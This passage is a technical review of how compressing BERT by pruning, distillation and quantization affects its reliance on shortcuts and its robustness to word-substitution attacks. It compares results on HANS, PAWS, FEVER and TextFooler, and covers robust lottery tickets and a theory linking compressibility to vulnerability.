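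| Model | Parameters (millions) | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | FEVER | FEVER-symmetric | Average relative bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 | 84.2 | 59.8 | 90.9 | 48.9 / 34.7 | 86.2 | 58.9 / 64.5 | 1 |
| Pruned, 20% | 87.2 | 84.4 | 55.5 | 90.7 | 47.2 / 33.5 | 86.5 | 57.0 / 64.6 | 1.088 |
| Pruned, 40% | 65.4 | 84.0 | 54.7 | 90.5 | 46.6 / 32.4 | 86.4 | 57.2 / 64.0 | 1.101 |
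| Pruned, 60% | 43.6 | 83.4 | 52.8 | 90.2 | 45.9 / 31.8 | 86.3 | 56.9 / 63.3 | 1.132 |
| Pruned, 70% | 32.7 | 81.8 | 52.2 | 89.5 | 45.4 / 30.7 | 85.9 | 56.6 / 63.3 | 1.127 |
| DistilBERT | 66 | 82.3 | 51.2 | 89.9 | 48.1 / 34.6 | 84.5 | 51.9 / 60.4 | 1.159 |
| MiniLM | 66 | 83.1 | 51.4 | 89.9 | 46.8 / 31.0 | 84.2 | 53.4 / 60.7 | 1.162 |
| First six layers of BERT | 66 | 80.8 | 51.6 | 90.0 | 46.0 / 32.4 | 84.4 | 52.6 / 60.4 | 1.155 |
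| Six layers, pre-trained without a teacher | 66 | 81.6 | 52.2 | 90.0 | 46.4 / 33.9 | 85.8 | 54.7 / 62.6 | 1.130 |

DistilBERT lost 1.9 points on MNLI but 8.6 on HANS. Pruning to 40% sparsity lowered the score by 0.2 points on MNLI but by 5.1 on HANS. Removing 28 attention heads had a similar effect. Du and colleagues made three models this way, which scored 84.0% to 84.2% on MNLI and 53.7% to 55.5% on HANS.

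The drop on HANS is larger than it looks, because it falls almost entirely on the half of the pairs where the shortcuts fail. If BERT-base and DistilBERT both got 98% of the true entailments right, then BERT-base got about 22% of the other pairs right and DistilBERT about 4%.

On FEVER-symmetric, DistilBERT loses a similar amount, but the pruned models lose little. On PAWS all the losses are small, though BERT-base's scores were already low, which left little room for a drop. *A Win-win Deal* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2022) reports that 44.2% of the Wikipedia pairs and 28.2% of the Quora pairs have the same meaning. A model that always answered "same meaning" would therefore score only 4.7 and 6.5 points below BERT-base.

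A higher PAWS score isn't always a good sign either, since random guessing would beat BERT-base on both sets. Liu and colleagues pruned BERT to 90% sparsity in several ways and measured F1, which combines precision and recall. One pruned model scored 71.6 on QQP and 55.7 on the Quora part of PAWS. Another, which kept more of BERT's ability, scored 79.5 on QQP but only 46.6 on PAWS.

Relative bias has a related weakness, because a model can improve its score by getting worse at the ordinary task. Between 60% and 70% sparsity, accuracy on HANS fell from 52.8% to 52.2%, but relative bias also fell, from 1.266 to 1.249. The pruned model had lost 1.6 points on MNLI, which narrowed the gap between its two scores.

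### Does distillation do harm beyond the loss of size?

Of the four six-layer models, the control pre-trained without a teacher had the lowest average relative bias, at 1.130. The truncated model's was 1.155, DistilBERT's 1.159 and MiniLM's 1.162. Du and colleagues conclude from this order that low capacity can't fully explain the loss of robustness and that compression itself contributes significantly.

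The accuracies behind these averages give a different impression, because most of the loss on HANS occurred without any distillation. The control without a teacher scored 7.6 points below BERT-base, and DistilBERT scored 8.6 points below it. This control, a truncated BERT, is also a weak example of an uncompressed model, since cutting out layers is a form of pruning.

Part of the distilled models' higher relative bias comes from their better clean accuracy. MiniLM and the truncated model scored almost the same on HANS (51.4% and 51.6%), but MiniLM scored higher on MNLI, so its relative bias was higher (1.309 against 1.247). If the truncated model had matched MiniLM's 83.1% on MNLI and kept its own HANS score, its relative bias would have been 1.308.

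Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, found the same pattern in a much larger set of experiments. They trained language and image models of several sizes with and without a teacher, using ordinary training and eight methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts, and ran each experiment with three random seeds. Models trained with a teacher did better on ordinary test data, but on the text benchmarks built to defeat shortcuts, the average difference between training with and without a teacher was within about one point in either direction.

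Cheng and colleagues describe the models trained without a teacher as less biased because the gap between their two scores was smaller. But a student that gets more ordinary examples right and just as many difficult ones is no less robust in any sense that matters to a user. Their results are better evidence that distillation fails to pass on the teacher's robustness. A stronger teacher did not reliably help either. For the smallest students under ordinary training, replacing a medium-sized teacher with a larger one widened the gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

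### How much HANS scores vary by chance

The differences between Du and colleagues' six-layer models are also small compared with the usual variation between training runs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pre-trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the output layer. Accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on MNLI, but from 0% to 66% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as the one above about the doctors and the lawyer.

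Overall HANS scores vary less than this because they average over many kinds of sentence. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained BERT-base with ten seeds and found an average score of 62.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a gap of about four points between the highest and lowest runs. They traced the instability mainly to correlated examples. Many HANS pairs are near copies, so a small change in the model can flip hundreds of answers at once, and the 30,000 pairs give much less precision than 30,000 independent ones would.

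If the same spread applies to Du and colleagues' models, the standard error of the difference between two three-run averages is

1.5 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 1.2 points

By this estimate, DistilBERT's 8.6-point loss on HANS is about seven standard errors, and the 5.1-point loss from 40% pruning is about four, so chance is unlikely to explain either. The control without a teacher beats DistilBERT by one point, which is less than one standard error.

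The true spread could be larger or smaller. The category results from the 100 BERT runs imply an overall standard deviation of roughly 2 to 3 points, which would weaken all of these comparisons. But models near 50% tend to vary little, because they answer "entailment" almost every time. ESIM, an older model that averaged 49.9% on HANS, had a standard deviation of only 0.15 points in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. The one-point lead might therefore be real, but it would only mean getting about 6% of the shortcut-defeating pairs right instead of 4%.

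The control did best on FEVER-symmetric, where it beat DistilBERT by 2.8 and 2.2 points on the two versions. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) gives spreads of 1.3 and 1.1 points for full-size BERT on those versions. By the same calculation, both leads are about two and a half standard errors. On PAWS, however, DistilBERT beat the control by 1.7 and 0.7 points.

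Repeating the fine-tuning also can't show how much the results depend on the pre-trained model. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pre-trained BERT-base 25 times with different seeds because a result from one copy may not hold for others pre-trained the same way. Du and colleagues had one copy each of DistilBERT, MiniLM and the control. These copies also came from different pre-training runs, so either the amount of pre-training or the absence of a teacher could explain the FEVER result.

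### Training time and a conflicting result

Du and colleagues also cite the differences between their three head-pruned models as evidence that capacity is not the only cause. These models are the same size, but their HANS scores differ by up to 1.8 points. That is about one and a half standard errors by the estimate above, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that pruning fine-tuned BERT to as much as 70% sparsity slightly raised its scores on HANS and PAWS. They suggest that pruning may remove some of the weights that encode shortcuts.

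The two studies gave their pruned models different amounts of training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI for three epochs, then pruned it over another five. Du and colleagues fine-tuned and pruned the model at the same time over five epochs, so it had to learn the task and recover from each cut within those five.

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) found in *The Heuristic Core* that BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off early in fine-tuning, while its accuracy on HANS began to rise much later. Extra training could therefore explain the gain that Liu and colleagues found, and slower learning could explain some of the loss that Du and colleagues found. Training each model until its HANS score stopped rising would separate the effect of pruning from the effect of stopping early. Neither result shows how pruned models perform under a word-substitution attack.

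### Which examples compressed models lose

Du and colleagues' explanation is that compressed models stay accurate on examples that a shortcut can solve and lose accuracy on the others. To test this, they used an existing split of MNLI's development set into 5,488 easy and 4,302 hard examples. An example is easy if a classifier given only the second sentence labels it correctly. Such a classifier can't compare the two sentences, so it must rely on patterns such as negative words, which are common in contradictions.

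At 40% sparsity, the pruned model got 91.0% of the easy examples and 74.9% of the hard ones right, a gap of 16.1 points. At 85% sparsity, accuracy was lower on both groups and the gap was 22.7 points.

This only partly supports their explanation. The division is based on clues in the second sentence, while HANS tests overlap between the two sentences, and a model could come to rely more on one shortcut without relying more on the other. The widest gap also comes from a model pruned far beyond 70%, the limit Du and colleagues set for their main comparison because training became unstable above it. And any weakened model might start failing on difficult examples first, whether or not it used a shortcut.

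Bhaskar and colleagues give more direct evidence by looking at which parts of BERT survive pruning. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, froze its weights, and searched 12 times, with different seeds, for sets of attention heads that reproduced the full model's answers on ordinary data. With half the components removed, every pruned model stayed within 3% of the full model on MNLI, but accuracy on HANS pairs that contain an "if" clause ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%.

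At 70% sparsity, the pruned models still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but failed on nearly every type of HANS pair they were tested on. Nine attention heads remained in all of the pruned models, and four of them mainly connect words that appear in both sentences, which is the information the overlap shortcut depends on.

The same nine heads were already important early in fine-tuning, before BERT began to do well on HANS. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that BERT first learns a small set of heads for simple patterns and later adds others that build on them. Pruning for accuracy on ordinary data keeps the first set, because most examples depend on it, and removes some of the later heads. Removing the first set instead sharply lowers accuracy on HANS, because the later heads use its output.

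Unlike Du and colleagues' method, theirs did not retrain the remaining weights, so their results probably overstate the damage from ordinary pruning. The results do explain how a pruned model can match BERT on MNLI and still lose most of what it had learned about word order.

### A similar loss in image models

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) had earlier found that pruned image classifiers lose more accuracy on some classes than on others. The team trained 30 models at each level of compression, so their averages are much more reliable than averages over three runs. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, pruning to 70% sparsity lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 75.0%. But the change in 372 classes differed significantly from the overall change, and the classes that did worse lost more on average than the others gained.

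At 90% sparsity, the 30 pruned models' most common answer differed from that of the 30 original models on about 10% of the test images. Those images were already difficult, since an unpruned model got only 39.8% of them right.

Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images without telling them which ones pruning had affected. Of the affected images, 43.6% required a choice between very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 8.9% of the others. The affected images were also more likely to have a wrong or inadequate label (20.1%, against 8.9%), so part of what a model loses in compression is the ability to reproduce mistakes in the data.

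The same could be true of the hard examples in MNLI. All 100 of the BERT models described above gave answers that didn't match the labels on the same 526 development examples, and McCoy, Min and Linzen note that some of those labels are arguably incorrect. But label errors can't explain the results on HANS, because the templates used to generate its examples determine the correct answers.

Hooker and colleagues also report that quantization did less uneven damage than pruning. One form of 8-bit quantization significantly affected 119 classes, while pruning to 90% sparsity affected 637. But the result depends on which models are compared. Pruning to 30% sparsity gave the same accuracy as that quantized model, 76.46%, and affected only 68 classes. Quantization affected fewer classes than pruning to 70% sparsity, which saves a similar amount of storage and affected 372.

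### Softening the teacher's labels on easy examples

If small models rely too heavily on easy examples, training could give them less reason to. Du and colleagues' remedy, Robust Model Compression, does this by making the teacher less certain about those examples:

1. The software prunes BERT to five levels between 20% and 85% sparsity and records the loss of each pruned model on every training example.
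2. It calculates the variance v of the five losses. A low variance means that pruning hardly affects the example, which the method treats as a sign that a shortcut can solve it.
3. It converts the variance into a difficulty score between α and 1: d = α + (1 − α) · (v − v_min)/(v_max − v_min). Du and colleagues set α to 0.5 for MNLI, 0.3 for FEVER and 0.2 for QQP.
4. It softens the teacher's probabilities t according to that score: t′ⱼ = tⱼᵈ / Σₖ tₖᵈ. The hardest example has a d of 1 and keeps its original probabilities.
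5. The compressed model trains on a loss that gives a weight of 0.9 to the softened probabilities and 0.1 to the correct labels.

Raising probabilities to the power d is equivalent to distilling at a temperature of 1/d, so the method gives each example its own temperature. With the raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 used earlier, the teacher gives the first label a probability of 0.87. If d is 0.5, the temperature is 2 and the three probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The student still learns which label is most likely, but training pushes it less toward high confidence in that label.

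An older method, confidence regularization, uses almost the same formula. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the exponent is 1 − β, where β is the probability that a deliberately biased model gives to the correct label. Researchers must know the shortcut in advance to build that model. Du and colleagues' variance can be computed without that knowledge, and it matched the existing division into easy and hard examples 82.8% of the time. However, their method treats an example as easy if every pruned model gets it equally wrong, because its variance is then low.

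The table compares the remedy with simpler ones on MiniLM and on BERT pruned to 40% sparsity. Focal loss gives more weight to examples the model is unsure about, and Just Train Twice gives more weight to examples a first model got wrong. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Training method | MiniLM, MNLI | MiniLM, HANS | Pruned BERT, MNLI | Pruned BERT, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.1 | 51.4 | 84.0 | 54.7 |
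| Distillation from fine-tuned BERT | 83.1 | 53.7 | 84.1 | 56.2 |
| Distillation with equal softening | 82.7 | 53.8 | 84.2 | 56.5 |
| Focal loss | 83.2 | 55.6 | 84.0 | 56.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 82.8 | 55.7 | 83.8 | 56.3 |
| Softening by difficulty | 83.7 | 57.8 | 84.2 | 58.6 |

The remedy raised six-layer MiniLM's score on HANS from 51.4% to 57.8%, about three quarters of the way to BERT-base's 59.8%, without adding parameters. The training method also changed the HANS scores of Li and colleagues' RoBERTa students. The MiniLM result is stronger evidence than the same-size controls that training matters as well as size.

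Plain distillation from a fine-tuned BERT also raised scores by 2.3 points for MiniLM and 1.5 points for the pruned model. This is some evidence against the idea that distillation itself does harm.

The evidence that softening by difficulty is better than the alternatives is weaker. On MiniLM it leads Just Train Twice by 2.1 points, which is less than two standard errors by the earlier estimate. The version with equal softening used an exponent of 0.9 for every example, while the full method goes as low as 0.5 on MNLI, so some of the full method's advantage over that version could come from stronger softening overall. Running the equal-softening version with a lower exponent would test this.

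The gains were also uneven across tasks. On FEVER-symmetric, MiniLM improved by 4.6 and 2.6 points. On PAWS it gained 2.4 points on the 677 Quora pairs but only 0.2 on the 8,000 from Wikipedia. Its accuracy on the hard examples in MNLI rose from 73.2% to 74.9%, a much smaller gain than on HANS.

The BERT-base in these comparisons was not trained to avoid shortcuts, although such training can help full-size models too. Liu and colleagues used a different method against shortcuts to raise the HANS score of the 24-layer BERT-large from 69.4% to 76.3%. If BERT-base improved by a similar amount, it would again be well ahead of the treated MiniLM.

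## Pruning BERT with and without regard to robustness

The pruning methods in the previous section kept the weights that were largest or that mattered most on ordinary data. Neither rule protects weights that help only when someone has altered the text. Since 2022, several studies have pruned BERT explicitly for robustness, and some of their pruned models resist TextFooler far better than the full model.

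### Lottery tickets

Much of this work builds on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. It holds that a large network contains smaller subnetworks, called winning tickets, that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone. Each weight has to start from the value it had when the full network's training began, which for BERT is its pre-trained value. Later work found winning tickets in BERT at sparsities from 40% to 90%, depending on the task.

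The usual way to find a ticket is iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Train the full model on the task.
2. Remove a fraction of the weights, starting with those closest to zero.
3. Train the remaining weights further, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model reaches the target sparsity.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their pre-trained values and fine-tune the subnetwork alone.

The search produces a mask m with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to remove. The ticket is m ⊙ θ₀, where θ₀ denotes the pre-trained weights and ⊙ multiplies each weight by its mask value.

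### Learning the mask under attack

Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, chose the mask by training it against an attack instead of by the size of the weights:

1. They fine-tune BERT, freeze its weights θ, and attach a mask value to each weight in the attention and feed-forward layers.
2. Training works by small adjustments, which are impossible if a mask can only be 0 or 1. The software therefore draws each mask value from a continuous distribution that piles up at both ends: s = σ((log(u/(1 − u)) + log α)/β), then m = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)). Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, σ is the logistic function, β sets how sharply the values cluster, and α is the number that training adjusts. Any s below about 0.08 gives a mask of exactly 0, and any s above about 0.92 gives exactly 1.
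3. For each batch, the software looks for a shift δ in the word vectors that increases the model's error. It then adjusts the masks to reduce that error while keeping few weights: min over m of [max over δ of L(f(x + δ; m ⊙ θ), y)] + λR(m). R is the average probability that a mask value is not zero, and λ sets how much this penalty counts.
4. After 20 passes through the data, they remove the weights with the lowest α in a single cut. The same ranking can produce a ticket of any sparsity.
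5. They reset the remaining weights to their pre-trained values and fine-tune them for three passes on ordinary text.

Step 3 shifts word vectors slightly, and the shifted vectors need not correspond to any real word, so the ticket never trains on TextFooler's examples.

### Equal sparsity, unequal robustness

Zheng and colleagues compared the robust ticket with an ordinary ticket and with a random subnetwork with the same share of weights removed from each layer. They also tested two defences for full-size BERT. FreeLB trains the weights on shifted word vectors, and InfoBERT adds penalties from information theory that discourage reliance on noisy features. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on clean text and after a TextFooler attack. The pruned models have a sparsity of 20% on IMDB (long film reviews), 40% on AG News and 30% on SST-2.

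| Model | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked | AG News, clean | AG News, attacked | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BERT | 94.1 | 12.2 | 94.7 | 14.9 | 92.0 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary ticket | 94.0 | 7.2 | 93.7 | 11.0 | 92.1 | 4.1 |
| Random subnetwork | 93.1 | 7.4 | 94.0 | 6.3 | 83.2 | 2.4 |
| Robust ticket | 93.8 | 55.6 | 94.9 | 28.5 | 90.9 | 26.7 |
| FreeLB | 94.8 | 27.2 | 95.2 | 24.3 | 91.6 | 14.4 |
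| InfoBERT | 95.2 | 32.4 | 94.4 | 25.1 | 92.1 | 18.3 |

On IMDB, the three pruned models have the same number of weights and nearly the same clean accuracy, but their after-attack accuracies differ more than sevenfold, so size can't explain the difference. The ordinary ticket's after-attack accuracy was 0.9 to 5.0 points below full BERT's across the three datasets, so pruning for accuracy alone seems to reduce robustness somewhat. This reduction is small compared with the effect of choosing a different mask.

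The robust ticket also had higher after-attack accuracy than full BERT on tasks that compare two texts. At 30% sparsity, it scored 18.4% on MNLI, compared with 7.7% for full BERT, and 47.2% on QQP, compared with 24.8%. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, it scored 17.0%, compared with 4.7% for full BERT, though InfoBERT reached 16.4% without pruning.

### Choosing a mask is a form of training

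Zheng and colleagues conclude that BERT already contains robust subnetworks, and that some of its weights harm robustness without adding to accuracy. The mask that selects the subnetwork goes through 20 passes of adversarial training before the last stage of their method, which uses only ordinary text. The robustness therefore seems to be a property of the subnetwork's structure, but adversarial training helped determine that structure.

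A mask can store a great deal of what such training teaches. BERT-base has about 85 million weights outside its word embeddings. Choosing which fifth of them to remove takes up to

−0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72 bits per weight

or about 61 million bits in total, nearly 8 megabytes. Liu and colleagues showed that masks can hold a whole task. They left BERT's pre-trained weights untouched and trained only a mask, and below 50% sparsity the result was competitive with a fully fine-tuned BERT.

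The ablations fit this view. When Zheng and colleagues trained the mask without the attack, after-attack accuracy was 5.4% on IMDB, 8.8% on AG News and 3.5% on SST-2, all below full BERT. When they kept the attack but chose weights by iterative magnitude pruning, accuracy was 15.1%, 16.1% and 6.2%. So the robustness depended on both the attack during training and a mask flexible enough to adapt to it.

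To separate the effect of the mask from that of the weights, Zheng and colleagues also took full-size BERT, kept the ticket's weights at their pre-trained values, and randomly initialized the weights that the ticket would have removed. After three passes of fine-tuning, this model scored 13.4% on IMDB, 21.8% on AG News and 15.7% on SST-2. After ten passes, it scored 18.6%, 24.6% and 27.5%, matching the robust ticket's 26.7% on SST-2 without being sparse. In the reverse test, they kept the ticket's structure but randomly initialized its weights, and the model scored at most 2.1%.

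### How much the robust ticket compresses

Zheng and colleagues tried sparsities from 10% to 90% and reported the most robust ticket for each dataset. They compared it with the ordinary ticket at the same sparsity, although the ordinary ticket might have done better at a different one. This favours the robust ticket, but not by enough to matter on IMDB. They attacked 500 reviews, so a score near 55% has a sampling error of about two points, and picking the best of nine sparsities might account for a few points of the 43-point gain.

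The low sparsity is a bigger limitation, because it makes the method more useful as a defence than as a way to shrink BERT. At 20% sparsity, the ticket still has about 68 million of the 85 million weights, and it runs no faster on ordinary hardware. Beyond a certain sparsity, robustness falls faster than clean accuracy, until the robust ticket is no better than an ordinary one.

It is also slow. Xi, Zheng and colleagues (2022) found in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* that it took about two and a half times as long as standard adversarial training and about three times as long as FreeLB.

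### Finding the mask early

Xi and colleagues avoided most of that computation. They pruned whole attention heads and whole feed-forward neurons, which makes the model faster as well as smaller. They multiplied the output of each head and neuron by a trainable coefficient and added a penalty that pushes the coefficients towards zero. While training BERT on shifted word vectors, they repeatedly listed the heads and neurons they would prune. The list settled after only 0.15 to 0.3 of a pass through the data, long before the weights did.

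The search stops once the list has barely changed five times in a row. Xi and colleagues then remove a sixth of the heads and 20% to 40% of the neurons, reset the rest to their pre-trained values and fine-tune on ordinary text. On IMDB, the whole process took less time than ordinary fine-tuning of full BERT.

These early-bird tickets scored 63.8% under TextFooler on IMDB, 41.0% on AG News and 28.8% on SST-2, compared with 58.6%, 35.2% and 28.6% for Zheng and colleagues' method in the same experiments. The early-bird tickets are at least comparable, but the evidence that they are more robust is weak, because their leads on IMDB and AG News are each less than two standard errors with 500 examples. When the search did not include the attack, the same procedure gave 6.4% on IMDB, close to the 6.2% of randomly pruned models.

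### A smaller gain in the second study

Full BERT's after-attack accuracy was much higher in Xi and colleagues' experiments than in Zheng and colleagues' original ones, at 28.6% rather than 14.9% on AG News and 17.9% rather than 5.0% on SST-2. The new AG News figure nearly matches the 28.5% that Zheng and colleagues reported for their robust ticket. With this stronger baseline, the robust ticket's gain over full BERT fell from 13.6 to 6.6 points on AG News and from 21.7 to 10.7 on SST-2.

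Longer training may be the reason, since Xi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for ten passes and Zheng and colleagues for three. It would also help explain why the full-size model with partly random weights improved so much between three and ten passes. Other differences in set-up could have contributed, but a comparison of pruning methods should train every model for long enough.

The gain persisted on IMDB, where full BERT scored 11.8%. However, InfoBERT's score rose from 32.4% to 49.6%, which cut the robust ticket's lead over it from 23 points to 9.

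The table gives Xi and colleagues' IMDB results for three attacks, in percent. One of them, TextBugger, misspells words as well as swapping them.

| Model on IMDB | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BERT | 11.8 | 23.2 | 7.8 |
| FreeLB | 35.0 | 53.0 | 29.0 |
| InfoBERT | 49.6 | 53.8 | 47.2 |
| Robust ticket | 58.6 | 63.6 | 58.0 |
| Early-bird ticket | 63.8 | 63.8 | 63.0 |

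BERT-Attack has looser limits than TextFooler and does more damage to full BERT, but the early-bird ticket scored almost the same under all three attacks. One explanation is that about 63% of the long IMDB reviews contain so much evidence for the right label that no small set of swaps can overturn it. Another is that the attacks change the wrong words. All three choose words by how much the model's confidence moves, and Raina and colleagues showed that this fails when a model is overconfident. Neither study reports a test with rescaled confidence scores, which would separate the two explanations. On AG News and SST-2 the tickets' scores vary widely between attacks, so the concern that the attacks are failing applies mainly to IMDB, where the reported gains are largest.

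### Masks that avoid shortcuts

Liu and colleagues used masks against shortcuts instead of attacks. They first trained a simple classifier that sees only shortcut features, such as the share of words that two sentences have in common. They then trained the mask on a combined prediction:

L = −log softmax(log p_model + log p_shortcut), evaluated at the correct label

If the simple classifier gives the right label a high probability, the loss is low whatever the main model does. The mask therefore learns mostly from examples that the simple classifier gets wrong. This method is called product of experts.

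Training a pruning mask on a debiasing loss, while keeping the weights of a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base fixed, raised accuracy on HANS from 68.3% to 75.2% at 50% sparsity and lowered accuracy on MNLI from 87.1% to 85.4%. The biased model therefore already contained a less biased one. Training the full-size model's weights on the same loss gave 76.2% on HANS, so the gain came from the loss, and pruning reduced it only slightly.

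Liu and colleagues also included HANS-style training pairs when searching for masks, to see how well a mask could perform. Between 20% and 70% sparsity, the pruned BERTs scored nearly 100% on HANS. This shows how easily a mask can be fitted to one kind of example, but it is little evidence that the model would handle unfamiliar sentences better.

### Pruning without retraining

At higher sparsity, the best results come from a method that never retrains the pruned model. Li, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Pruning*, argue that a pruned model's robustness depends on how much pre-trained knowledge it keeps. If pruning damages what the model knows about word meanings, a synonym becomes just an unfamiliar token. Their method therefore tries to make each pruned layer reproduce the original layer's output:

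1. They fine-tune several BERTs with different settings, rank them by accuracy under attack, and average the weights of those that improve robustness. This gives a robust full-size model to start from.
2. They run a small set of examples through the model and record each layer's inputs X and outputs Y.
3. In each layer, they remove the weight whose loss changes the output least, measured by w²/[H⁻¹]ₚₚ, where H = XXᵀ and p is the weight's position. They adjust the remaining weights to make up for the loss, then repeat.
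4. Before pruning the next layer, they recompute its inputs from the layers already pruned and refit its weights to give the original output. This keeps errors from building up.

The table compares the method with robust tickets, which Li and colleagues ran themselves. The figures are after-attack accuracies under TextFooler, in percent.

| Sparsity | IMDB, Li | IMDB, robust ticket | AG News, Li | AG News, robust ticket | SST-2, Li | SST-2, robust ticket |
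|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30% | 57.3 | 55.7 | 48.6 | 33.4 | 42.3 | 28.9 |
| 50% | 53.2 | 31.5 | 48.5 | 28.8 | 43.1 | 24.8 |
| 87.5% | 35.6 | 6.5 | 41.3 | 8.3 | 37.6 | 7.8 |

At 87.5% sparsity, about 11 million weights remain outside the embeddings. On IMDB, this pruned model scored 35.6% under attack, compared with 7.4% for an ordinary full-size BERT. The pruned model's clean accuracy was 91.6%.

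The comparison with robust tickets is uneven, though, because the robust tickets started from pre-trained BERT, while Li and colleagues' method started from the averaged model, which already scored 44.4% on IMDB, 48.5% on AG News and 30.4% on SST-2.

A fairer comparison is with iterative magnitude pruning from the same averaged model. At 50% sparsity it scored 7.7% on IMDB, and 14.3% with FreeLB added, so nearly all of the starting robustness disappeared. Du and colleagues' remedy for shortcuts did little better, at 14.7%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the loss of pre-trained knowledge during pruning. But these methods also retrain the model, which Li and colleagues' method doesn't, so retraining may have caused the loss of robustness. Further fine-tuning removed the apparent robustness of Xu and colleagues' quantized BERT. Fine-tuning Li and colleagues' pruned model again would show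 whether it loses its robustness too.

On IMDB and SST-2, pruning raised after-attack accuracy well above that of the starting model, although step 3 uses no attacked text. On SST-2 at 50% sparsity, after-attack accuracy rose by 12.7 points while clean accuracy fell by about 3 points. Quantizing BERT as the last step also raised after-attack accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that sparsity acts as regularization, as Xu and colleagues suggested for quantization. As with quantization, distorted confidence scores may instead explain the higher after-attack accuracy, and Li and colleagues report no test for this.

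### A theory of compressibility and robustness

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why some ways of making a model compressible could make it vulnerable to attack. It studies layers in which a few neurons, or a few directions, carry most of the strength. Such layers are easy to compress because the rest can be removed, but an attacker can produce a large effect with a small change to the input along one of the strong directions.

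For directions, their bound on a single layer is

σ₁ ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) · (√h / k) · ‖W‖

σ₁ is the most that the layer can stretch any input. ‖W‖ is the overall size of its weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), and h is the layer's width. The k strongest directions carry all but a share ε of the layer's total strength, and β measures how unequal they are, with 0 meaning equal. The bound rises as k shrinks, and it rises further if one of the strong directions dominates the others.

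Suppose a layer has a width of 100 and an overall size of 10. If its strength is spread equally over 100 directions, each has a strength of 1, and the layer amplifies no attack. If its strength is spread equally over only four directions, each has a strength of 10/√4 = 5, so an attack along one of them grows fivefold. Two such layers could multiply the attack by 25 if their strong directions lined up.

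For a whole network with two classes, the main result is

loss under attack ≤ ordinary loss + δ · L · ‖C‖

where δ is the size of the attack, ‖C‖ the size of the output layer's weights, and L the product of the layer bounds, corrected for how well the strong directions of neighbouring layers line up. In plain terms, the damage an attack can do is limited by its size times the most that the network can amplify it, and concentrating the weights raises that limit.

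A higher bound doesn't prove that a model is more vulnerable, so the experiments are important. In the example with four directions, the layer bound is 25 when the true stretch is only 5. In a small network, the bound and the measured loss of robustness correlated at 0.947. Barsbey and colleagues then trained larger image models to be more or less compressible, and the more compressible ones were easier to attack, even after adversarial training.

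In this theory, training a model to concentrate its strength makes it vulnerable. Cutting the weak neurons after training leaves the strong ones unchanged, so the pruned model keeps the original's weakness. The theory also applies more to removing neurons or directions than to removing scattered individual weights, which Zheng and colleagues removed. It assumes small, continuous changes to the input, but replacing a word moves its vector by a large jump.

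Barsbey and colleagues preserved more robustness by pruning each layer according to how concentrated it was than by removing the same share from every layer. Xi and colleagues' result for BERT matches this. After-attack accuracy on IMDB was 1.2% when they removed equal shares of heads and neurons from each layer, and 63.8% when they ranked heads and neurons across the whole model. Clean accuracy differed by 0.2 points.

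### Why studies of image pruning disagree

Studies of image models disagree on whether pruning harms robustness, improves it or makes no difference. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) describe one study in which removing many small weights substantially reduced robustness, and another in which removing whole structures improved it without adversarial training. They attribute the disagreement to differences in what is pruned, when and by what rule, and in whether the model had adversarial training.

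Their own experiment found that pruning had almost no effect on robustness. They trained a three-layer network on attacked images of handwritten digits, removed up to 80% of its weights and retrained it. Accuracy under a strong gradient-based attack was 91.2% without pruning, 92.3% at 60% sparsity and 89.6% at 80%, with standard deviations of about one point. Recognising digits is an easy task, so the network may have had more weights than it needed.

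*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) tests a method that removes the weights most sensitive to differences between styles of image, such as photographs and sketches. It reports that the pruned networks resisted attack substantially better than the dense ones, and that their lead grew with the strength of the attack until both kinds of model failed. The paper suggests that attacks may exploit the same weights that are sensitive to style, but notes that sensitivity to style and sensitivity to attack are different.

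Robustness also depends on how much of the model is pruned. Barsbey and colleagues cite work in which moderate sparsity improved robustness and extreme sparsity reduced it, and Zheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in BERT. Barsbey and colleagues also cite benchmarks in which methods designed for robust pruning of image models were only marginally better than pruning by weight size. In BERT, by contrast, the choice of pruning mask made a large difference under attack.

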